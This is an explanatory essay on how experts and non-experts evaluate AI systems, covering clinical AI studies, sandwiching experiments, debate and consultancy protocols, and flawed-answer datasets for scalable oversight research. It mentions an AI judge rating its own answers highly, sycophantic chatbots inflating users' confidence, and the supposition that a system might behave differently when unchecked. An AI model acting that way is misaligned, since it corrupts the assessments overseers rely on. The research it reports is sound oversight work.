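Two studies from 2026 show how much can depend on the panel. Both compared general-purpose models with OpenEvidence, a specialised tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Vishwanath and colleagues, in *Nature Medicine*, ranked the general models higher. Feng, Patel and colleagues, in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, ranked OpenEvidence first on their question set, Real-POCQi.

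TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes the three parts of the *Nature Medicine* study. On 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4% and OpenEvidence 89.6%. On 500 HealthBench items, GPT-5.2 scored 88 out of 100 and OpenEvidence 62.6. Clinicians then judged answers to 100 real queries. They rated the general models clearly highest, and OpenEvidence about the same as the AI summaries in Google Search.

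In the Real-POCQi study, physicians saw two unnamed answers side by side and said which was better on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first on the other four dimensions.

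| | *Nature Medicine* study, real queries | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 12 clinicians from one institution | 149 physicians in 36 US states |
| Matched to specialty | Not known | Yes |
| Questions | 100, from users of an enterprise version of ChatGPT | 620, from users of OpenEvidence |
| Marking | Three raters per answer, each answer scored alone | 1,156 comparisons of paired answers |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
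| Ranked higher | General models | OpenEvidence |

Newer general models cannot explain the reversal. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other two general models were more recent versions in the study where they lost. OpenEvidence may have improved between the studies. It has no public version number, but Vishwanath and colleagues first submitted their paper in December 2025, and Feng, Patel and colleagues used the version available on 15 June 2026.

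The questions are a more likely cause, since each set came from the users of one kind of product, and clinicians may take different problems to each kind. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), a report on the dispute, the physician Adam Rodman describes using OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

But the order also reversed on questions from the same benchmark. Feng, Patel and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence still led, with a win difference of +14.1 points on accuracy. In the *Nature Medicine* study, it had been about 25 points behind GPT-5.2 on HealthBench. According to Spichak, three AI models marked the answers in that study. The samples and model versions were not identical, but the reversal suggests that the marking method matters as well as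 the choice of questions. A physician comparing two answers can give credit for strengths that a rubric's writers did not anticipate.

Physicians' ratings may partly reflect the length of the answers. In the Real-POCQi study, GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. Every system had a positive win difference on accuracy in the comparisons where its answer was the longer one. The raters may have mistaken detail for correctness, or the longer answers may have been better. Length does not explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long.

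The way the raters were recruited is also a reason for caution. OpenEvidence collected the data, emailing 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.8% responded and 1.2% completed the survey. It also paid the raters, as Spichak notes. About half had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among the rest but did not disappear. The researchers had no affiliation with the company, fixed their analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. They have also released the questions, answers and ratings. OpenEvidence accused the *Nature Medicine* team of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the team had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, a member of that team, replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the results.

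Even when a panel is large, only one person may judge each answer. The 1,156 comparisons in Real-POCQi covered 620 questions and six possible pairs of systems, so usually only one physician judged a given pair of answers. When two did, their ratings were within one step of each other on a five-point scale 74–77% of the time, compared with 52% for ratings chosen at random. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four dimensions and only 0.09 on verifiability. The median time per submission was 127 seconds.

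Both studies therefore measured which answers physicians preferred, and neither checked those preferences against known outcomes or a better-informed source. A physician asked which answer is "more factually accurate" can only go by what she knows or looks up. The studies used different raters, questions and marking, so we can't attribute the difference between their results to a single cause. Giving each panel the other's questions would be more informative than a third study with another design.

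Feng, Patel and colleagues also gave the same comparisons to three AI judges and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely their rankings matched the physicians'. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Averaged over the five dimensions, it was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which rated its own answers highly. Combining the three judges gave −0.07. The judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, so they disagreed mostly about the lower places. Tau is coarse with only four systems to rank. The physicians found little difference between Claude and Gemini on accuracy, yet a judge that swapped those two and got everything else right would score only 0.67.

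### Raters who prefer the system to their own profession

Experts might be expected to favour answers from their own profession, so a panel that prefers an AI system looks like strong evidence for it. Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) report a very clear case in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*. Their system and 17 practising audiologists (hearing specialists) each held text consultations with simulated patients. Four audiologists then scored the transcripts on a 21-item rubric, with two scoring each transcript, without knowing which were the AI's.

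The AI had a higher average rating than the audiologists in all 58 cases, with an overall mean of 4.30 out of 5 against their 2.96. All four raters favoured the AI, by margins of 0.64 to 2.34 points, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual rater. Agreement between raters was moderate. The transcripts were anonymous, so raters had little chance to favour the audiologists out of professional loyalty.

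A bigger problem is that Li and colleagues had used the same 21-item rubric to build the system. An AI evaluator used it to score the system's practice consultations on 73 other cases, and software turned the lessons into 19 rules for the system to follow. Some rules correspond directly to rubric items, such as checking that the patient has understood. The human audiologists never saw the rubric. The researchers acknowledge this circularity and point out that blinding the raters does not remove it. A fairer test would give the human audiologists the rubric too, or have the raters use one that the developers had not seen.

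The detailed scores fit this worry. The largest gap, 1.92 points, was on helping the patient follow the advice, for example by writing out a plan. An audiologist may be able to do this well but not think of it while typing to a simulated patient. The gaps in avoiding unsuitable tests and treatments were much smaller, and the AI and the audiologists did not differ significantly in how often they made things up. Some differences did concern safety. Both raters judged that the audiologists had handled urgent referral wrongly in 17 cases and the AI in one.

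Li and colleagues also examined the 19 rules and found several that clinicians would have to revise before they could be used with patients. One discourages urgent re-referral once a specialist has assessed a sudden symptom, with no exception if the symptom gets worse. Another calls for considering a problem beyond the inner ear whenever certain reflexes are absent, although severe ordinary hearing loss can also eliminate them. These rules may not have affected the 58 cases, but the system scored higher in every case while they were in force, and the researchers found the danger by reading the rules, not from the raters' scores.

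The raters could recognise a thorough consultation even when their colleagues had not produced one, which fits the idea that checking can be easier than producing. The study is therefore decent evidence that the AI did more of what the rubric asks for, but weaker evidence about diagnosis. The raters did not see the known diagnosis for each case, so they marked the AI's suggestions by their own knowledge. If the system had made a mistake that audiologists generally make, they would probably have accepted it. Four of the seven researchers are affiliated with Orka Labs, a company in Shanghai, so an independent replication would be useful.

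### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions cross so many fields that no member of a panel can answer them, but each specialist may still be able to rule out answers from her own field. For example, a cardiologist can be sure that a patient's breathlessness does not come from the heart without knowing its cause. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to estimate a system's accuracy from such partial judgements.

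Suppose each question has K possible answers, exactly one of them right, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the answer in her field is right. If she says yes, the evaluator has the correct answer; otherwise, the evaluator has ruled out one wrong answer.

Let s again be the system's accuracy, and let h be the share of ruled-out cases in which the system had given the very answer that the specialist ruled out. A correct answer never counts towards h, because the specialist rules out only wrong ones. When the system is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong answers, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. She therefore catches the error with probability 1/(K − 1), so

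h = (1 − s) / (K − 1)

Rearranging gives

s = 1 − (K − 1)h

With four possible answers and a hit rate of 5%, the system's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%, and nobody had to know the right answers to calculate it.

Ruled-out answers give a less precise estimate than known answers, because most verdicts miss the system's errors. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of n known answers takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/s) ruled-out ones, where K is the number of possible answers and s is the proportion the system gets right. In the example, that is about 335 for every 100 known answers. With 16 possible answers and a system that is right 20% of the time, it would be 7,100.

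The formula also requires the evaluator to choose the specialist at random. Doctors normally refer patients to the specialists who seem most relevant, and those specialists would tend to rule out the tempting answers. Suppose a system that is 85% accurate always errs by choosing the most tempting wrong answer. If the specialists always rule out that answer, the hit rate is 15% and the formula gives an accuracy of 55%. If they never rule it out, the hit rate is zero and the system appears perfect. Random choice avoids both errors, but it means asking some specialists about patients whom nobody would normally send to them.

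The specialists must also be reliable in their own fields. Suppose there are four possible answers and each specialist wrongly rules out the correct answer in 10% of the cases where it lies in her field. About 3% of all ruled-out answers are then correct. A system that is right 85% of the time would appear to be right about 77% of the time, and a perfect system about 90%. The method spares specialists from judging outside their field, but if a system knows more than they do within it, some of its correct answers will still be marked wrong.

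Yin and colleagues tested the formula on multiple-choice benchmarks, using the answer keys to generate the ruled-out answers. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, 300 ruled-out answers gave an average estimate of 92.67% over three runs, against 92.66% from the complete key. On MMLU-Pro, a broader exam benchmark, the average estimate was 77.0%, against 78.0% from the complete key, but individual estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Combining ruled-out answers with some known correct ones made the estimates much steadier and brought the MMLU-Pro average to 77.97%, the same as with the complete key.

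They also tried two tasks closer to real divisions of expertise, sorting financial reports by industry and medical abstracts by type of disease. For the medical abstracts, the estimate from ruled-out answers alone was 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from known answers. For the financial reports, a smaller set with 16 possible industries, the estimates were 10.8% and 19.4% respectively, and the first had a standard error of about 16 points.

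These tests confirm the mathematics, but they don't show how well real specialists would do, because the wrong answers were ruled out using an answer key, so no correct answer was ever ruled out. Medical fields also overlap, so an allergist and a dermatologist might both claim hereditary angioedema, or each might leave it to the other. The method requires a fixed list of answers, which means an evaluator could use it to test whether a tool names the right disease, but not to judge a treatment plan written in prose.

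## The sandwiching experiment

Evaluators who rely on an expert panel can't find out how often it is wrong, because nobody who knows more checks its verdicts. A sandwiching experiment avoids this problem by using a task on which some people know more than the supervisors. Non-experts supervise, without expert help, a model that is better at the task than they are. Experts then judge how well the non-experts did, or the researchers compare the results with answers they held back. The experiment gets its name because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and the experts.

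Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021, with medical advice as her leading example. GPT-3, a large language model of the time, had learned a great deal about medicine but might still answer a question about symptoms as a random internet user would. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ask whether people who are not clinicians can get a model to give only appropriate advice without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. These people might ask the same question in many ways and accept only answers that stay the same and come with reasonable-sounding evidence. That would catch random errors, but not a popular misconception that the model repeats every time.

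### Three parties and two loops

The design has three parties:

- The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but they lack some knowledge or skill that it requires.
- The model has most of the necessary knowledge but does not reliably use it well.
- The experts can judge the task reliably. They take no part until the end.

In the inner loop, the non-experts try a way of supervising the model, judge the results as best they can, and change their approach until they are satisfied. The experts check the model's answers only after the non-experts have finished. In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' findings to improve the method and start another inner loop. They want a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because in real use there may be no experts to correct it.

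Suppose general physicians question a decision-support tool about 100 patients with swelling and decide which of its answers to accept. They are not allowed to ask an allergist or look anything up. Stored blood tests then show which of their decisions were right. If the tool recommends icatibant for a patient with hereditary angioedema and the physicians reject it, this counts as their mistake, not the tool's.

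A simple measure of success is the share of the gap between non-experts and experts that the method closes:

share closed = (a − u) / (e − u)

Here u is the non-experts' unaided score, a is their score with the method, and e is the experts' score. If non-experts go from 50% to 70% and experts score 90%, the method has closed half the gap.

This figure can be high even when the non-experts have exercised no judgement. If the model is right 85% of the time, people who accept all its answers will also score 85% and close 87.5% of the gap. Researchers therefore also need to report the deference baseline, the score a rater would get by accepting every answer the model gives.

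### The first test

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran the first test and relaxed Cotra's design in two ways. The non-experts could only chat with a fixed model, whereas Cotra would have let them train it. The team also used answer keys instead of experts, which limited the tasks to questions with known answers.

The experiment used two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. MMLU draws on exams from high-school to professional level, so many of its questions need specialised knowledge. QuALITY's questions are about short stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The participants had five minutes per question, so they could not read the story in full.

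Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the help of a chat model and a different 100 without it. In each group, one person scored far higher than the others without help, with 84% on MMLU against an average of 57% for the other four, and 89% on QuALITY against 49%. The researchers excluded both people because neither seemed to lack anything the model could supply. The researchers suspected unusual talent for trivia and speed-reading, but could not rule out cheating. Including the two would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. The exclusions fit the design, but they make it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help.

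| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individuals who used the model closed about 55% of the gap on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. They did more than defer to it, since accepting the answers from its best method, which picked the most promising of 20 attempts at reasoning, would have closed only 26% and 41%.

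These shares are approximate. The expert figure for MMLU is an estimate of what a committee of specialists would score. The share closed would be 65% if the true figure were 85%, and 48% if it were 95%. One person's score on 100 questions also has a margin of error of 8 to 10 percentage points.

The participants described in their notes how they beat the model. On MMLU, they learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option separately as a true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time to expose inconsistencies. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story for them. They saw the correct answer after every question, which helped them learn which tactics worked. People supervising a model in practice would not have this help and would have to decide for themselves when a method was good enough. The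 feedback does not seem to have taught the participants much, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves.

The model made people more confident, sometimes more than their accuracy justified. On MMLU, average confidence rose by 26 percentage points, from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose by 18. Calibration error, the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy, rose from 6 to 12 points. On QuALITY it fell from 17 to 7, because people working alone had been underconfident.

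The combined votes were far too confident. They reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions and 89 QuALITY questions, but were right on only 81% and 88% of these. This may be partly because the participants' probabilities were multiplied together as if their errors were independent, although all of them had consulted the same model. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded plausible, and did not consider the method good enough for high-stakes use.

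### Making a rater weaker on purpose

The participants were weak raters on MMLU because they lacked knowledge, as the three physicians did in the angioedema case, and on QuALITY because they lacked time. They could check any single claim against the QuALITY story but didn't have time to read all of it, much like a clinician who could check an AI-written note against the recording of a visit but has dozens of notes to sign.

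Researchers can also hide from the judge the text that contains the answer. This creates a large gap between judge and model even if they are equally capable, and researchers can measure the upper limit on the judge's performance by revealing the text. But this gap differs from a gap in expertise because the judge can close it by reading the right quotation. A physician who has never learned that adrenaline does not work in hereditary angioedema will not find that fact in the patient's notes.

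A fourth option, artificial sandwiching, replaces the non-expert with a smaller model. This cuts an experiment from weeks to hours, so researchers can try many versions of a method before recruiting anyone. However, if the two models differ only in ability, the smaller one does best by accepting every answer, and the experiment doesn't test the method. To avoid this, researchers often instruct the larger model to defend a wrong answer some of the time. They also have to find out whether people would respond to the method as the smaller model does.

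### Help from a critic or a debate

In Bowman's experiment, people had to find the model's mistakes by questioning it. A second model can instead write a critique that points out possible errors, as in Leike's example of code. Saunders and colleagues tried this in 2022 on summaries of texts. People who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than they did unassisted, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). But critic models sometimes invent problems, which could lead a rater to reject good answers.

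In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for different answers over several rounds, and a weaker judge picks one. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. In the angioedema case, one copy might argue for an allergic reaction, and the other would point to the brother's swellings and the lack of hives. The physicians could then weigh the two arguments without having to remember the disease.

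Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people using AI are often in the judge's position, deciding whether to accept one model's answer. A clinician using a decision-support tool is an example. In many experiments, though, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 50%, whereas a clinician who always agreed with a good tool would usually be right.

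Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran the best-known test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They took hard QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories, each with two possible answers, and hid the stories from the judges. The debaters could read and quote the stories, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Each debate had three rounds. The 21 human judges had passed a training and test phase, and they got no feedback on their answers after the initial training.

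| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge can read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

For the model judges, debate closed a little over 60% of the gap and consultancy only 13%. For human judges, debate closed 97% of the gap if readers of the story would score 89%, and 70% if they would score 100%. The 89% score is probably too low, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly.

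The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. Model judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, and less accurate when the consultants were. This is probably because a persuasive debater who is wrong faces an equally persuasive opponent, while nobody answers a consultant.

Much of this success may depend on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues expected that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. A debate about a patient could also quote the patient's notes. A dispute about what the findings mean would be harder to settle, unless the judge could also look up trusted medical sources.

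Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate still helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. They used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and models of equal or lower ability as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all types of task. The more important comparison was with judges who answered alone, and debate was clearly better only when the text was hidden from the judge. On text questions with nothing hidden, one mid-strength judge did slightly better with debate than alone, another showed no significant change, and the weakest did worse.

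Kenton and colleagues also had the consultant defend the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how a real tool works. On the text questions with nothing hidden, that answer was right 84% of the time. The judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones.

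This trade-off can lower a rater's overall accuracy when the system is usually right. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time, and a debate raises a rater's sensitivity from 20% to 50% while lowering specificity from 95% to 90%. The rater catches more than twice as many bad answers, but accuracy falls from 91% to 88%. In medicine this may still be worthwhile if the bad answers are dangerous and a wrongly rejected answer only leads to a second look.

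### Debate since 2024

Later experiments have helped explain the mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose an answer and let a critic agree or disagree with it, so neither had to defend something it considered false. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judges saw everything the debaters saw. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, judges accepted bad answers at a rate 7 to 10 percentage points lower with debate than with consultancy, and rejected hardly any more good ones. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings.

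Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without testing them. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave most of the benefit and that further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, an evaluator could test the critic and the judge separately beforehand and might avoid running a full debate.

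Experiments with people have been more consistent, though the gains are smaller than in Khan's study. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements on little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or merely supported early research. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single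 consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

The improvement is real, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The participants had no hidden text to recover and no verified quotations, so their task was closer to judging medical advice than Khan's task was. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Some participants also answered a related question that the debate had not covered. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether they had learned anything they could apply to other questions.

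Weaker models did not respond to debate as people did. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was just short of statistical significance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they were poor substitutes for people who scored 41% unaided. An artificial sandwiching experiment needs a judge that is weak on the test questions themselves, because a judge can rank below the debater on general benchmarks and still know most of the answers.

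Prior beliefs also affect how people judge a debate, a problem that *Confirmation bias* (2025) examines. Although research on such oversight protocols is now several years old, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### Helping people specify what they want

In all the debate experiments, a judge has to settle a question with a definite answer. Non-experts may also struggle to tell a model what they want. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with people who wanted a website but didn't know how to specify one. The model had to write a product requirements document, which sets out what a piece of software should do.

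Their method divides the job into a tree of small decisions. At each branch, the model asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The model summarises the answers, uses them to revise the remaining questions, and writes the document at the end. For example, a user who could not write a rule for sending alerts can still say whether she would prefer too many alerts or too few.

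The researchers tested the method on 37 cases. For each, they had a model write a requirements document for an existing website and treated that document as what the user wanted. In most of the tests, another model played the user and answered questions with this target document in mind. An AI judge then scored the resulting document by the share of the target's requirements it met.

| Model writing the document | No questions | Free conversation | Structured questions |
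|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The headline result is a 54% improvement in Gemini's score, from 0.359 with free conversation to 0.554. But free conversation had made Gemini's documents worse than asking nothing. Compared with asking nothing, the improvement was 19% for Gemini and about 4% for Claude. The researchers describe the resulting documents as expert-level, although even the best average left a third of the requirements unmet.

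The study is structured like a sandwiching experiment, but models filled most of the roles. The simulated user's answers matched the human annotators' consensus 67.7% of the time, not much below the annotators' 72.2% agreement with each other. Three AI judges also agreed closely, but Kohli's results with nine judges showed that models can agree because they share errors. People checked whether the scoring criteria were reasonable, but not whether the judge had applied them correctly to the documents. Only one real non-expert used the system, on ten cases, and the scores rose as that person answered more questions.

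The idea could suit a patient who is choosing between treatments and knows what he can tolerate but not which options exist. The website results are too preliminary to show that it would work for such a patient, and Zhou and colleagues say the method is not intended for safety-critical uses. They also warn that the system may build on an early misunderstanding and settle firmly on the wrong goal.

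### Answers with known flaws

A sandwiching experiment needs questions that non-experts get wrong and experts get right, and these are becoming hard to find as models improve. Elasky and colleagues looked for benchmarks in programming and logic and found that most were either too easy for current models or unreliably labelled.

Most experiments also record only whether the rater accepted or rejected an answer. A rater who rejects a treatment plan because of a harmless detail gets the same credit as one who spots the dangerous dose. The FindTheFlaws collection records where the errors are or what they consist of, so researchers can check whether a rater, critic or debater found the real one. It has five parts:

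| Part | Subject | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, science, engineering and finance | 95 questions |
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | 319 questions |
| CELS | Law, surgery and the invented language Lojban | 452 arguments |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Graduate-level science | 191 questions |
| Python650 | Programming | 648 problems |

A model drafted wrong solutions to the graduate science questions, and specialists, most with doctorates, edited many of them to make the errors subtler. They aimed to fool a non-expert who had a calculator and time to search the internet. For half of the programming problems, a model inserted bugs, and the researchers kept only programs that failed the tests and whose bugs the same model then missed. The other half come with correct programs written by people.

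Reliable expert judgements for a sandwiching experiment can be hard to obtain because experts disagree. In the surgical part of CELS, two doctors checked 2,383 sentences from AI-written arguments. At least one of them objected to 1,077 sentences, but both objected to only 598. Recchia and colleagues labelled the 479 sentences that only one doctor objected to as ambiguous.

Adversarial MedQA was harder still. The researchers chose exam questions so that an older version of GPT-4 would get 80% of them wrong. Two clinicians then answered each question and assessed the model's answer. They could use the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question, but each clinician agreed with the official key only 51% to 59% of the time. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician agreed with the key. Either the clinicians or the key may have been wrong in these cases, and some of the disagreement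 may come from British-trained doctors answering American questions.

The clinicians could also see the model's answer, which may have influenced them. One clinician answered all the questions, and on the first 149 agreed with the model 69% of the time and with the answer key 46%. The researchers then revealed that the model did badly on such questions, and on the remaining 170 both figures were 58%. The other clinicians, who split the second set of answers among them, showed no such change.

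Recchia and colleagues marked the 97 disputed questions as unreliable and left them out of their main results. This makes the remaining answers more trustworthy but probably also removes some questions where the key was right and both clinicians were wrong. The angioedema case would have been one of them if neither clinician had recognised the disease.

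## Whether success in sandwiching carries over to systems above every expert

A sandwiching experiment depends on experts who can check the result. Nobody can do this for a system that is better than every expert, so evaluators would have to trust a method of supervision because it had worked on weaker systems. That inference has five premises:

1. The non-experts did well by the experts' measure.
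2. They did well because of the method, and not because they deferred to a model that was mostly right.
3. The experts' measure was itself correct.
4. The gap between the non-experts and the model resembles the gap between experts and the future system.
5. The system behaves the same way when nobody can check it.

The inference depends on all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only 33%.

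Non-experts' results vary a lot when judged by the experts' standard. Debate closed most of the gap in Khan's experiment, but left people not far above guessing in Carro's. Researchers can also get a good result by luck if they keep trying new methods against the same experts. If 20 useless methods each have a 5% chance of looking good, the chance that at least one will is 64%. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a similar warning in 2021, when commenting on a draft of Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, the post that proposed sandwiching. He thought the experts' verdict is a real check only if researchers don't try too many times.

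### Deferring to a model that is mostly right

Suppose people can answer 55% of a set of two-option questions correctly, and a model can answer 85%. The people see the model's answers and accept 29 out of every 30. On the other one, they use their own judgement, which is right 55% of the time. Their score rises to 84% (0.85 × 29/30 + 0.55 × 1/30). If experts score 95%, the method appears to have closed 73% of the gap between these people and the experts. But the people have barely supervised the model, since they reject fewer than 2% of its wrong answers and would have scored slightly higher by accepting everything.

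Beating the deference baseline doesn't prove good supervision either. Suppose the people know the answers to 10% of the questions and guess the rest, which also gives them 55%. If they answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the others, they score 86.5% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.85), assuming the model does equally well on both kinds of question. That is better than they or the model could do alone, but they have not judged any of the model's reasoning. Their advantage over the model would shrink from 1.5 points to 0.1 if the model were right 99% of the time, and would disappear if it knew everything they know.

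In *Confirmation bias*, a team that included two of the researchers behind FindTheFlaws argued that this strategy probably contributed to the results of Bowman's experiment. They reanalysed the conversations and found that, on MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before correct answers and 5.6 before wrong ones, and did best when they sent none. Those who restarted the conversation were also right less often. The team found the same patterns in a replication with a stronger model.

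People probably also talk longer about harder questions, so these figures don't show that the questioning was useless. On QuALITY, where participants could not have known the answers beforehand, the team found no such pattern, and people still beat the model. That result is therefore better evidence that the method itself helped.

The team also ran two experiments of its own. Both used two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, and the model was right 75% of the time in both.

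| Experiment | Help | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 55% |
| First | Chat with the model | 69% |
| First | Arguments for both answers, then chat | 73% |
| Second | Model's answer, then online research | 74% |
| Second | The same, plus suggested research questions | 73% |
| Both | Deference baseline | 75% |

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5. The researchers passed on the tactics that Bowman's participants had recommended, according to the extended version of *Confirmation bias*. People who only chatted with the model did significantly worse than the model alone. Those who first read an argument for each answer were not significantly worse than the model, but the planned tests found no significant difference between the two groups. Offering a bonus made no significant difference either.

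Each participant got one question on which the model's initial answer was wrong. Participants answered correctly in 72 of these 192 cases, fewer than expected from tossing a coin. In 20 of the 72, the model had given the right answer during the chat. In 40, the participant had drawn out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would not work on a model whose mistakes are consistent.

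Reading both arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this analysis. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) offers some support. It defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was highest when people saw an explanation that only defended the answer, and lowest when they saw the answer's merits and demerits. The measure can also show when people are deferring to the model. In the example of the people who scored 84%, false trust is 15%, the same as the model's error rate, so their checking has filtered out almost nothing.

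The second experiment gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI and gave a last estimate.

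Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. For a Lojban translation, one question was whether "klaku" means "cry".

People given these research questions did not differ significantly from those without them in accuracy or in the probability they gave to the correct answer. Among the first 67 people to finish, those with the questions did slightly worse (72% against 74%). The remaining 39 received different instructions and a bonus for correct answers, and the difference disappeared. Scores varied so little that the data are hard to reconcile with a benefit of more than about one percentage point on the questions tested.

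In both groups, the research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though they moved towards wrong answers less than towards right ones. Many took a failure to find contrary evidence as a reason to believe the model. One participant, struggling with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, probably explains part of this. The research questions did not fix the problem, perhaps because they were poor. Specialists reviewed those for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and judged that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

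A chatbot's ordinary behaviour can have a similar effect. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Their confidence in their guesses rose by 9.5 points when the chatbot confirmed those guesses and fell by 20.6 when it gave them contrary evidence. With a GPT model on its default settings, confidence rose by 5.4 points, statistically equivalent to the rise with deliberate confirmation. People who test a model by talking to it may therefore become more confident without good reason.

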